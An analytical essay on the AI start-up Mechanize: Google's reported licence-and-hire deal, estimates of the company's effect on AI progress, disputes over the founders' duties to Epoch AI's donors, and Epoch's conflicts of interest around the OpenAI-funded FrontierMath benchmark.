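These scores don't show the limits of AI in October 2026, since the list leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. They also come from a single task, and Yang and colleagues warn that the ranking may not match general skill at software engineering. Sonnet is Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, so it would be odd if Sonnet 4.6 were really better at software engineering than both versions of Opus. If Anthropic was a customer, it may have trained its models on similar tasks, which would raise their scores.

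Even so, the gap between Google and its two main American rivals is too wide for luck alone to explain. Three months after Mechanize published a test on which Google's models did badly, Google was negotiating for the people who wrote it.

### What Google agreed to

Business Insider reported the talks on August 5, 2026, citing four people who knew about them. eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight* describes them as advanced, but the terms could still change and neither company would comment. The plan that 凤凰网 relays is a licence-and-hire deal, in which Google would license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff to evaluate and develop models, without buying the company. Mechanize would continue as a company and keep ownership of its technology, which it could also license to others because Google's licence would be non-exclusive.

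By September, when Business Insider reported that the deal was complete, Guive Assadi was running what remained of Mechanize. 新浪网, relaying that report, says the financial terms are now public, but the only figure it gives is the $1.5 billion discussed in the earlier talks. Google may have paid more or less than that.

Sina (新浪网) calls the transaction a talent acquisition. The phrase is common in the industry but misleading here, since Mechanize still exists and expects to continue other business. A large company has good reason to prefer this arrangement because it gets the people and technology quickly and may avoid the scrutiny that US and British competition authorities give to an ordinary merger.

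Google had made similar deals before. In July 2025 it agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for staff and licensing rights from the coding start-up Windsurf, after OpenAI's attempt to buy the company collapsed. Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports that Google took no stake in Windsurf. In May 2026 Google paid roughly $100 million to obtain a licence from Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

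| Start-up | Reported sum | People who moved to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group |
| Contextual AI, May 2026 | About $100 million | Chief executive Douwe Kiela and others, more than 20 in all |
| Mechanize, August–September 2026 | More than $1.5 billion under discussion, final sum not reported | Chief executive Tamay Besiroglu and more than a dozen engineers |

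Google paid less than $5 million for each researcher it hired from Contextual AI, including the licence. The sum under discussion for Mechanize is about $43 million per employee, including the many who did not move. If Google paid anything like that, it must have thought these people or their methods were unusually hard to find elsewhere.

### Other suppliers of environments

Mechanize was a small firm competing with much larger ones. Surge, which began by supplying human-labelled data, reportedly had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 from customers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. By September 2025 it had set up a separate group to build RL environments. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, was valued at $10 billion and was telling investors it planned to build environments for coding, healthcare and law. Fleet and Deeptune, like Mechanize, are young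 firms that specialise in environments. The big laboratories also build their own, and they know better than any supplier what their models get wrong.

Sherwin Wu, an engineering head at OpenAI, said on a podcast in 2025 that he was "short" on start-ups selling RL environments, meaning he expected them to do badly. He thought the field was very competitive, and that AI research changed too fast for outside firms to serve the laboratories well. Mechanize did better than this suggests, but the competition matters more for judging its effect on AI, because a laboratory that could not buy from Mechanize had plenty of other places to spend the money.

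### A rough estimate of the effect

The counterfactual effect of Mechanize is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had founded it. Suppose the company supplied 5% of all the environments that laboratories use, and that rivals would have supplied four fifths of those in its absence. It then added

5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%

to the total supply. If that supply doubles every year, reaching any given level takes

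ln(1 / 0.99) / ln 2 ≈ 0.0145 years

less than it would have without the company, or about five days. AI itself would come forward by less than that, because progress also depends on chips, new algorithms and ordinary training data.

The answer changes a good deal with the two assumptions:

| Mechanize's share of environments | Part that rivals would have supplied anyway | Net addition | Time gained if supply doubles yearly |
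|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 1 day |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 5 days |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 13 days |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 4 weeks |

A 5% share of the industry's spending on environments is probably a generous estimate for Mechanize. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Five per cent of $1 billion is $50 million. Even if all 35 people at Mechanize had earned $500,000, its payroll would have been $17.5 million, so sales of $50 million would have been nearly three times payroll. Some software companies reach that ratio, but reaching 5% of the whole industry's spending, rather than one laboratory's, would have been much harder.

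It is harder to say how much of the work rivals would have done without Mechanize. Anthropic would still have had its budget, and Surge, Mercor or Anthropic's own engineers could have done the work, but they might not have had enough people who could build a difficult environment with a reliable grader. The answer depends on where Mechanize found its staff. Hiring engineers who would otherwise have joined a rival supplier or an AI laboratory mostly moved them within the industry, but an engineer who left a bank for $500,000 a year added to the industry's workforce, and salaries like that may have attracted several.

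Even a few days matter by Barnett's estimate of the harm from delay, but both sides talked about Mechanize as though much more than a few days depended on it.

### Why the effect could be larger

Counting environments treats a careful one as equal to a careless one. Yang and colleagues would reject that, since faulty graders reward models for the wrong things and better grading is what they claim to sell. Suppose that Mechanize made 5% of the environments, but each was three times as useful for training as the average from other suppliers. Its share of the useful material would be

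(5 × 3) / (5 × 3 + 95) ≈ 13.6%.

If rivals could have replaced only half of that, the net addition would be nearly 7%, and the time gained would be about five weeks. Google's interest is some evidence that Mechanize's environments are unusually good, but a proper test would be to train copies of one model on environments from different suppliers and compare how they perform on new tasks.

Other firms may also copy Mechanize's methods, which would make its influence greater than its own sales indicate. Mechanize published posts explaining how it refined the grading of GBA Eval, and a competitor could apply the same idea to other programs that always behave the same way given the same inputs. But part of the idea was already public. People who compete to finish games quickly have long exploited the console's predictability, and Yang and colleagues call it well known. The methods behind the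 confidential contracts would be more valuable to a rival, and they are more likely to spread when staff change jobs than through blog posts.

The effect would also be larger if Mechanize worked on the main bottleneck in AI progress, as Ngo feared at the launch. If environments for long, independent tasks were scarcer than chips or new algorithms, more of the five days would carry over to AI as a whole.

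Better coding models also speed up the research behind the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues put the strength of this loop at about 9%, against the 15% it would need to sustain itself. On those rough figures, each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times the original improvement. Five days would become about thirteen, provided that all the later rounds had time to happen. Closer to the 15% threshold the multiplier grows very quickly, so a small company could matter much more in a world where AI research was almost able to sustain its own acceleration.

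Each of these adjustments is plausible, and several could hold at once. Together they could raise the estimate from a few days to a month or two. An estimate of a year would require Mechanize to be able to do something important that Surge, Mercor, the younger specialists and the laboratories could not learn to do in that time, and the public evidence gives no sign of this.

### What the Google talks add

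A price of more than $1.5 billion seems hard to reconcile with an effect of a few days. If Google could have got the same help from another supplier for a few million dollars, it would have had little reason to discuss that price. The talks are therefore some evidence against the assumption that rivals could have replaced four fifths of Mechanize's work, at least at short notice.

But Google had its own reasons to hurry. On the day the talks became public, it announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several leading researchers had left for competitors. A company in that position will pay a great deal to catch up with models its rivals already sell.

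Suppose businesses spend $50 billion a year on coding agents, and better training lets Google take an extra 3% of those sales from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google gains $1.5 billion in annual revenue, even if its agent is no better than theirs and customers can't do anything new. A start-up's price reflects what one buyer expects to gain, including what it expects to take from competitors, but those transfers aren't part of the start-up's counterfactual effect on AI progress.

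The deal may have slowed some of Google's rivals. Before it, Mechanize's engineers could build environments for several laboratories. According to 新浪网, those who moved now work only for Google, mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and the final tuning of its behaviour. The non-exclusive licence lets Mechanize keep supplying other laboratories, but without its founders and with a much smaller staff. If Anthropic had relied on the people who left, the deal helped Google partly by setting Anthropic back.

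Such hires also don't guarantee a lasting advantage. Mohan, who came from Windsurf, took charge of Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, but a year later Google was still looking for outside help with programming. Noam Shazeer returned to Google in 2024 through a similar deal with the chatbot company Character AI, and the Chinese news site ifeng reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

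It is too early to see the effect of the Mechanize hires in Google's models. 9to5Google reported the announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, but Besiroglu had joined only in August, and most of the work on a model that large must have been done earlier. If a later Gemini only matches Claude and GPT at programming, Google may still think the hires were worth the money, though its customers could already have bought something just as good. A clear lead on tests that Mechanize's former staff did not design would be a reason to raise the estimate.

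## Whether the founders broke an obligation to donors and colleagues

Mechanize's founders may have treated their old funders unfairly even if the company changed the date of automation by only a few days. Critics who spoke of betrayal in April 2025 often combined several accusations. Some meant that the founders had taken results that donors paid for and used them for the opposite purpose. Others meant that the founders had broken a promise, or only that they had changed sides.

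These accusations need different evidence. To prove misuse, a critic would have to find Epoch's work in Mechanize's products. To prove a broken promise, a critic would have to find the promise itself, which should appear in a grant agreement or in something a founder said when asking for money. To show that the founders changed sides, a critic would need evidence that they had once been on the other side.

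### What the critics said

In a reply on X, which Dyos quotes, Holly Elmore accused Besiroglu of changing sides. She asked him "How could you?", told him that his plan was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI", and called him a traitor. She did not mention a grant, a promise or any result from Epoch in the reply, and she gave no evidence there that Besiroglu had ever shared her aim.

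Barnett later complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that a prominent member of the movement had called him a "sellout and traitor" just because he had co-founded an AI start-up. Michael Dickens, another forum user, replied that the actual reason was that Barnett had accepted money for AI safety work from people who wanted to slow AI down, and was now "allegedly" using the results to speed it up. Dickens said he did not know which results Mechanize was using, and he called it a betrayal only if the allegation was true.

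Chris Leong, also a critic of Mechanize, thought Dickens had misdescribed the donors. Leong suggested that a funder such as Open Philanthropy might want to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding AI up, which is different from paying someone to slow it down. Dickens agreed and corrected his comment. He now said it was clearer that Barnett had used his knowledge of AI trends to decide he could profit from starting an AI company, though he admitted he did not know exactly what had gone into the decision.

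That smaller claim is probably true, but it doesn't amount to misuse. Erdil and Barnett had set out the business case for broad automation in an Epoch publication before the launch, where any investor could read it for free. Donors had paid for public research, and anyone may use public research to start a company. It would be different if the founders had used information Epoch kept private, such as what an AI company had told Epoch's staff in confidence, but no critic has named a case of this.

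### Barnett's denial

Barnett rejected the accusation of misuse. He said Mechanize was an entirely new company with its own funding, none of which came from donations he had received in the past. He also said that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and used it to speed AI up, and that the founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use of benchmarks, datasets, or tools" from his previous jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that supported him at Epoch had no condition about slowing AI.

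Leong found this helpful but noticed that the word "meaningfully" left Barnett plenty of leeway. Barnett replied that he saw no point in continuing unless someone showed evidence that he had acted improperly. He also compared the way people were treating the accusation to the behaviour of a cult, and later conceded that the comparison had not helped. Leong had pressed him because many effective altruists had once believed what they heard from OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when they should have been less trusting.

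Leong was right that the denial is loose, because a company could reuse part of an old tool and sincerely think the reuse too small to count. Barnett was also describing a plan in 2025, before Mechanize had built most of what it sold. But nobody has published evidence of reuse. When one forum user wrote that the founders were "basically" using Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up idea, another asked for a source. The first answer was only that the founders had worked at Epoch, which Open Philanthropy had funded.

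GBA Eval, a test in which a model writes a game-console emulator, is the only Mechanize product that outsiders can examine closely. It has little in common with FrontierMath. Epoch now publishes results from GBA Eval.

Epoch's work shortly before the founders left is a better place to look for overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of its donors and clients, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 in January 2025 for the pilot of a new benchmark. Epoch also did a small benchmark pilot in 2024 for Anthropic, which reportedly later became a Mechanize customer, and worked with METR on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. The list does not name the staff who did this work. Someone with access to both organisations could compare these pilots with the first environments Mechanize sold, which would test Barnett's denial much better than arguing about its wording.

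It would also help to know when the founders began planning the company. According to a second-hand account on the forum, Marcus Abramovitch, an investor in the company, convinced the three that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for what they wanted to do. If that is accurate, they had considered a nonprofit, possibly while they all still worked at Epoch. Discussing a future company with an investor in one's own time is not improper, but building it during hours that donors were paying for would be. Nobody has shown that the founders did so.

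### Who owns work done at Epoch

Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. In the United States, work that employees do as part of their jobs normally belongs to their employer, and tax law forbids charities from transferring property to insiders for less than it is worth. Besiroglu was Epoch's associate director, so under those rules he could not have just taken a benchmark with him, and Epoch could not have given him one.

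In June 2025, Epoch AI said it might negotiate "a fair price" when staff want to make money from work they did there. That is therefore close to the minimum one would expect. Epoch said it would put its mission first in any such deal. It did not mention a deal with Mechanize, and such a deal would be hard to reconcile with Barnett's claim that the company and his earlier work had no financial overlap. The simplest explanation is that Mechanize bought nothing because it was using nothing that needed a licence.

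FrontierMath would have been harder to sell, because OpenAI had commissioned it. In the same statement, Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, which suggests it had given up at least some of its rights to FrontierMath. If so, Mechanize might have needed OpenAI's permission as well as Epoch's.

Payment would settle the question of property, but a donor might still object. Suppose a donor who fears faster AI progress gives Epoch $200,000 to build a benchmark that will warn the public about what AI can do, and Epoch later sells Mechanize the right to train models on it for the same amount. Epoch can use the money to build another benchmark, but the donor has helped produce training material for the faster AI they fear. Epoch could refuse such a sale because its mission comes first, but its mission is to improve public understanding of AI, and it is neutral about whether AI should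 advance faster. A donor who wanted to prevent such a sale would have to make that a condition of the grant.

### What the grants were for

Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, was Epoch's largest donor. Forum users have put its support at about $9 million. The grants from 2022 and 2023 add up to $9,071,123, so the figure is right for those two years. It leaves out later grants, including at least $4.2 million that Epoch received before the launch. These are the amounts and dates on Epoch's own list, with purposes filled in from the funder's descriptions where they are more specific:

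| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | A public tracker of data centres |
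| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

By the end of March 2025 the total was about $13.3 million. The April 2025 grant raised it to $21.8 million. Epoch gives only the month of the grant, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy approved it before or after the founders announced Mechanize on April 17.

The date of the $4.1 million grant is also in some doubt. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, gives the date as February 2025 on its page *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), ten months later than the date on Epoch's list. One of the dates may be wrong, or they may refer to different stages of the grant.

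None of Open Philanthropy's published descriptions of its grants to Epoch mentions slowing AI. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) describes Epoch as an organisation that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI. For the 2023 grant, Open Philanthropy added that Epoch's research would help forecast the economic effects of advanced AI. That covers much of what Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu worked on, including Erdil and Besiroglu's review of explosive growth. Open Philanthropy described the small grant of February 2023 only as support for Epoch's "worldview investigations".

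Most of the money was general support, which a charity can spend on any of its work. The funder filed the grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so it clearly hoped that better forecasts would help people deal with those risks. But it published no conditions on what Epoch's staff should believe or where they could work afterwards.

These descriptions are short public summaries, and the full agreements could contain other terms. Barnett's claim about the grant that supported him fits everything the funder has published, though he qualified it with "unless I am mistaken". Epoch or Coefficient Giving could settle the matter by releasing the agreements.

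### What donors could expect

A duty can exist without a written condition. Someone who gives money to a food bank, for example, should not have to specify that the staff must not sell the food. One of Barnett's critics on the forum similarly argued that an obligation could exist without a clause about slowing AI. Since Open Philanthropy gave the money as part of its work on AI risk, Epoch's leaders knew what the funder hoped for.

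But Open Philanthropy had paid for measurements and forecasts, and it received them. Another forum user saw the arrangement as a fair trade between people with different but overlapping values. The funder got research it wanted, and the staff gained skills and a reputation they could take elsewhere. Most research jobs fit this description, and a foundation that pays for a chemist's training does not usually expect a say in where the chemist works next.

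Barnett has an especially strong defence because he had been open about his views and, by one defender's count, had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. Open Philanthropy employs people to examine its grants, and they could have asked Epoch about its researchers' opinions or attached conditions to the funding. Another participant thought that funders who were worried about researchers' views were partly responsible for not taking these steps.

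Smaller donors, whom Epoch had approached on the Effective Altruism Forum, had less opportunity to ask questions. One user who reviewed the fundraising and recruitment posts found no specific reference to the AI safety community, but no disclaimer either. An individual who donated after reading such a post can more credibly claim to have misunderstood than a foundation with its own AI staff can. But that complaint would apply more to Epoch, which wrote the posts, than to Barnett or Erdil, who were researchers.

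As a co-founder and associate director, Besiroglu had more influence than Barnett over what Epoch told donors. Dickens eventually drew this distinction too, saying that Besiroglu had behaved badly but that he was not sure Barnett had. He suspected that Epoch's founders had misrepresented themselves but did not quote anything they had said to a funder.

If Open Philanthropy approved the $4.1 million in February 2025, it committed to two years of support about two months before Epoch's associate director, Besiroglu, announced that he was leaving with a colleague to start a company. The funder would surely have wanted to know about the departures, because losing senior researchers changes what a two-year grant can buy. Besiroglu may not have decided by then, or he may have told the funder. If he had decided and let Epoch accept the money without mentioning it, the charge against him would be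 much stronger than anything his critics have published. If Epoch's date of April 2024 is right, the $4.1 million doesn't raise this concern, but the $8.5 million grant in the month of the launch does raise the same question.

Coefficient Giving has not acted as if Epoch cheated it. It made its largest grant to Epoch, $22.7 million, eighteen months after Mechanize launched, when it had had plenty of time to object. The grant is good evidence that Coefficient Giving still values Epoch's work, but it could also think that Besiroglu treated it badly.

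The founders' colleagues at Epoch had less to complain about. Epoch had parted with the three on friendly terms, and one employee wrote on the forum that people will naturally use what they learn from working with others for whatever purposes they think best. Researchers elsewhere who spoke freely to Epoch's staff may disagree, and some may now share less, but none has described the founders breaking a confidence.

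### Unspent money

Sevilla's growing scepticism about AI risk led one forum user to ask whether Epoch should return donations it had not yet spent. The user worried that Epoch's description of itself might have been accurate when it raised the money but out of date by the time it spent the money. A donor might not have paid for several years in advance if they had known how its leaders' views would change.

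The user compared this to an advocacy group that raises money from progressives and then moves towards the political centre. Such a group should not use the old donations to promote its new position. But the user thought any change at Epoch was smaller, and there was a stronger case that its donors had got the research they paid for.

It is possible to get a rough idea of how much money was at stake. Suppose Epoch spread its April 2023 grant evenly over the 30 months from April 2023 to the end of September 2025, the date to which it had been trying to cover its costs. When Mechanize launched, five and a half months' worth would have been left:

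$6.92 million × 5.5 / 30 ≈ $1.3 million.

If Epoch's outlook had already changed by the beginning of 2024, about $4.8 million, or 21 months' worth of funding, would have remained. The amount depends heavily on the date of the change, and Sevilla says he changed his mind often. He also says his views differ from those of his employees and of Epoch as an organisation. It would therefore be hard to say when Epoch stopped being what its donors had paid for.

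Another forum user asked whether the same rule would require 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, to return donations because it decided to focus on AI. That change affected the service donors were paying for, whereas Epoch's main service stayed the same. Its estimate of how much computing power went into a model should not depend on whether the person making it fears AI. Epoch would have owed its donors a refund if it had used their money to campaign for faster AI, but it says it does not lobby or advocate for particular policies.

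Open Philanthropy could also have asked for its money back, but it gave more instead. Individual donors had less leverage. Epoch could have offered them a refund at fairly low cost. Its donor list, which leaves out gifts below $70,000, includes only $100,000 from individuals before 2025, all from Carl Shulman in March 2023.

### The lawyer and the timber company

Barnett called it "absurd" to suggest that past donors could bind him permanently. The forum user who had argued that a duty needs no written clause agreed that it should not be permanent, but thought a limited period was reasonable. The user gave the example of a new lawyer who wins a competitive job at an environmental group called Treehuggers. The group spends money and senior staff time training the lawyer for several years, and the lawyer builds a reputation there, then goes straight to a well-paid job at Big Timber. The user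 would regard that lawyer as something of a traitor and a sell-out.

Parts of the example fit Mechanize well. The founders became experts and made useful contacts while donors were paying them, and they went straight from their old jobs to the new company. Besiroglu and Erdil still worked at Epoch when they announced it. The founders could also earn far more from the company than from a research salary.

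But an environmental group exists to oppose companies like Big Timber, while Epoch never campaigned against AI companies and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI among its clients. The lawyer would also know Treehuggers' plans for its court cases. Professional rules bar American lawyers from representing a new client against a former one in the same or a closely related case without the former client's consent, but that rule would let the lawyer join Big Timber and work on something else.

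A closer comparison would be a forester at an institute that measures how quickly forests grow and publishes the results. Conservationists pay most of the institute's costs, and timber companies buy some of its reports. The forester has often said in public that the country should cut down more trees. If he leaves to open a sawmill, the conservationists may regret having paid his salary, but he has not deserted them. They would have good reason to be angry if he had told them he wanted to protect forests, or had taken the institute's unpublished maps.

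The user who invented the lawyer would similarly "probably acquit" Barnett of breaking a norm in the real case, but warned others not to conclude that no such norm exists. Another commenter cited a dictionary definition of "sell-out" as someone who betrays their principles for advantage, and pointed out that Barnett was acting on his. Someone then worried that nobody could ever be a sell-out under this definition. A third person replied that an Epoch employee who hid data or held back a report in return for a job at an AI company would qualify, though no one has accused Mechanize's founders of doing that.

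Marius Hobbhahn also took skills that donors had helped pay for when he left Epoch for Apollo Research, but nobody called him a traitor. If the duty was to remain neutral, he broke it too. The critics can answer that his work on AI safety served the donors' cause, whereas Mechanize worked against it. That is consistent, but it means they are asking for loyalty to that cause, which Epoch did not make a condition of hiring.

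Governments often deal with this problem by restricting what officials can do after they leave office. American law bars many senior federal officials from lobbying their former agency for a year. It also permanently bars former officials from representing someone else before the government on a specific matter they handled personally. These rules protect the public from favours and inside influence, and help avoid the appearance of them. They do not generally stop an official from taking a job in the industry.

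A similar rule at Epoch would have let the founders start Mechanize immediately, but it might have barred Besiroglu and Erdil from approaching Epoch on the company's behalf for a year, until about May or June 2026. Mechanize released GBA Eval in May 2026, so the rule could have delayed Epoch's use of the test by a few weeks, depending on when the two left and who approached whom.

Donors who wanted more than this could have asked Epoch's staff to promise not to join or start an AI company for a year or two. California, where Mechanize is based, does not enforce most such agreements, so the promise would have depended largely on the founders keeping their word. It would also have put off some good applicants. But staff would have known what they were agreeing to, and anyone who joined or started an AI company within that time would have broken a promise. There is no public sign that anyone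 asked Barnett, Erdil or Besiroglu to make such a promise.

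## Forecasters with money at stake

Starting Mechanize gave the founders a financial stake in a subject on which people had trusted them to be impartial, though it broke no known promise. Epoch also had a financial interest, because AI companies were paying it to measure their models.

Someone has a conflict of interest when they are trusted to judge impartially but stand to gain from a particular judgement. This is different from bias and from dishonesty. A surveyor who values a house that her brother hopes to buy has a conflict of interest before she starts the valuation. If she wants him to get the house and honestly arrives at too low a figure, her judgement is biased. If she knows what the house is worth and writes down less, she is being dishonest. Even if she gets the value exactly right, the seller would still have good reason to want a different surveyor.

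### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of new, unpublished mathematics problems. A model that has seen a problem and its solution in training may reproduce the answer instead of working it out, so secrecy was part of the test's appeal. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, and said it had solved just over 25%.

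Hours before the demonstration, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI was paying for the test. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025), a Fortune column, brought the complaint to the general press. Its title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, who was describing OpenAI's presentation of o3, not Epoch.

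Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the material with anyone else.

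The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI as the funder without OpenAI's permission. Epoch had asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 demonstration, which explains why the public did not know. But Epoch admits that it was always free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. In June 2025 it said that it had told only the contributors who asked.

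The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that the contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements about the problems, and that most reportedly believed only Epoch would use their work. Had they known OpenAI was involved, some might have refused the work or asked for more money than they would from a nonprofit. They lost that choice regardless of how OpenAI used the problems. Besiroglu, who would announce Mechanize three months later, apologised on Epoch's behalf and said it should have pushed harder to be open with the contributors.

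According to a footnote in the clarification, Nat Friedman, who later backed Mechanize, had paid for the pilot of FrontierMath. He therefore supported Besiroglu's work at both the nonprofit and the company, though nothing suggests that the first payment led to the second.

### Whether OpenAI's access distorted the scores

Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders could not check this, and it did not rule out using FrontierMath scores as a target when choosing between versions of a model. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used the test to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but outsiders could not check that either.

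A holdout set, meaning problems whose solutions a developer does not have, allows a partial check for memorisation. A model that has memorised solutions should do better on the problems its developer had in full than on the holdout set. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch would choose the holdout problems at random from a larger set, which makes the two groups about equally hard on average. He promised that the test would be "airtight", in a post that Montti quotes in Search Engine Journal.

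With only 50 problems, though, the check can detect only a large difference. A model that solves 25% of such problems on average will often score six points higher or lower on 50 of them by chance. A score of 45% on the problems OpenAI had and 25% on the others would look very suspicious, but 30% against 25% could easily be chance.

The holdout set was also unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's 25% score, and nobody outside the company had confirmed the result. Besiroglu wrote in January as though Epoch could already use the set to verify results, while Glazer said Epoch was still developing it.

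Epoch published its own test of o3 on April 18, 2025, the day after the founders announced Mechanize. The public version solved only about 10% of the problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* attributes OpenAI's higher figure to a version with more computing power. The gap therefore does not show that OpenAI cheated, but it was embarrassing for the company. Epoch's decision to publish the result anyway is good evidence that OpenAI's money had not bought favourable treatment.

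A later test gives more direct evidence about OpenAI's access. Tier 4, a harder set of 50 FrontierMath problems, has two public examples. Of the other 48, OpenAI had 28 with their solutions, and Epoch withheld both the problems and solutions for the remaining 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, including five of the 20 withheld. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI did not have and 11% of those it had, whereas memorising solutions would produce the opposite pattern.

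With only eight problems solved, at least five would fall in the held-back group about 18% of the time even if access made no difference. The comparison would also fail to show whether OpenAI had used its 28 problems to choose better training methods, because the model would probably have improved on the other 20 as well.

Rute (2025), an AI researcher who disclosed his conflicts of interest, thought people were judging the affair too harshly. He wrote that AI companies had said for years that they tried not to train directly on other well-known mathematics tests, and that people had loosely trusted them. He expected the FrontierMath results to more or less hold up, and the Tier 4 comparison somewhat supports this. But even if every score were accurate, the mathematicians would still have a complaint, because Epoch had not told many of them whom they were working for.

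### Epoch's disclosure rules in practice

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025 it added that it would give AI companies equitable access to future benchmarks, either by releasing them publicly or by offering paid access to any company. It also said it would clearly name the funders of any benchmark it released.

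Tier 4 was an exception to Epoch's promise on access because OpenAI had commissioned it before Epoch made the promise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the current version, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and refers readers to a conflict of interest statement.

AI companies also pay Epoch to evaluate their models. In 2025 Google and xAI each paid for a report on one model's mathematical abilities. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* and *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* both disclose the payment near the top and say that Epoch kept editorial control. Clients therefore cannot soften a bad finding, but a client that expects one can decide not to commission a report. As a result, the paid reports could make the industry look better than it is even if each one is fair.

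There is no sign that Epoch softened its findings about these clients. In its summary of the Grok 4 report, Epoch wrote that the model still tends towards laborious calculation and relies on background knowledge. Epoch also ranked xAI's Grok 4 Heavy behind both the OpenAI and Google models in the Tier 4 test that included GPT-5 Pro, although xAI was a paying client that year.

Epoch's terms differ most clearly from the original FrontierMath deal in Open Problems, a newer collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check whether a proposed solution is correct. On the collection's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, it commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively. OpenAI is a client for this too, but competitors can now buy the same access, though a small laboratory may not be able to afford it.

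Epoch was less clear about a major correction to FrontierMath in June 2026, when it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *Our funding* page, which lists its donors and clients, shows that OpenAI commissioned a "FrontierMath Data Audit" the same year. The audit probably contributed to the correction, but Epoch's short notes on the new version do not mention it. Epoch was plainly right to fix the errors, but because OpenAI owns most of the test and competes on it, readers of the corrected scores should be able to learn about the audit without searching a client list.

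Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) raises a similar problem. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch tested five models, including a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. Epoch then gave Astra alone many more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

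Epoch stressed that the extra attempts did not count towards Astra's official score, which was still 3%. It also published the problems and the code, so no company has private access. But the announcement leaves out who paid for the computing and what conditions OpenAI attached to early access. A $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for computing, listed two months earlier, could have covered the cost. In June 2025, Epoch worried that confidentiality agreements for testing unreleased models might prevent it from sharing what it learned. Epoch left fuller details to a paper, but many people will read only the announcement.

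### Clients, regulators and shares

AI companies are only some of Epoch's customers. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* advertises a retainer service that answers clients' questions within 24 hours and includes forecasts of the AI market. Epoch's past and present clients include the investment businesses Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater's AIA Labs, as well as the European Union's AI Office.

The AI Office enforces rules on general-purpose AI models, and some of the developers it supervises also pay Epoch. If the office asked Epoch how many companies a new threshold would cover, the answer could affect whether an Epoch client has to meet extra safety requirements. Accountants face a similar problem, and many countries restrict the other services they can sell to companies they audit. To manage such conflicts, Epoch relies on disclosure, editorial independence and its policy of not recommending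 laws.

Disclosure is less useful without amounts. Epoch publishes the size of most large donations but not what its clients pay, and it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. One forum user guessed that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. If OpenAI paid that much, its payment was between about a tenth and almost half the size of Open Philanthropy's $4.1 million grant. Epoch could show how dependent it is on each client by publishing the client's share of its income, without revealing contract details.

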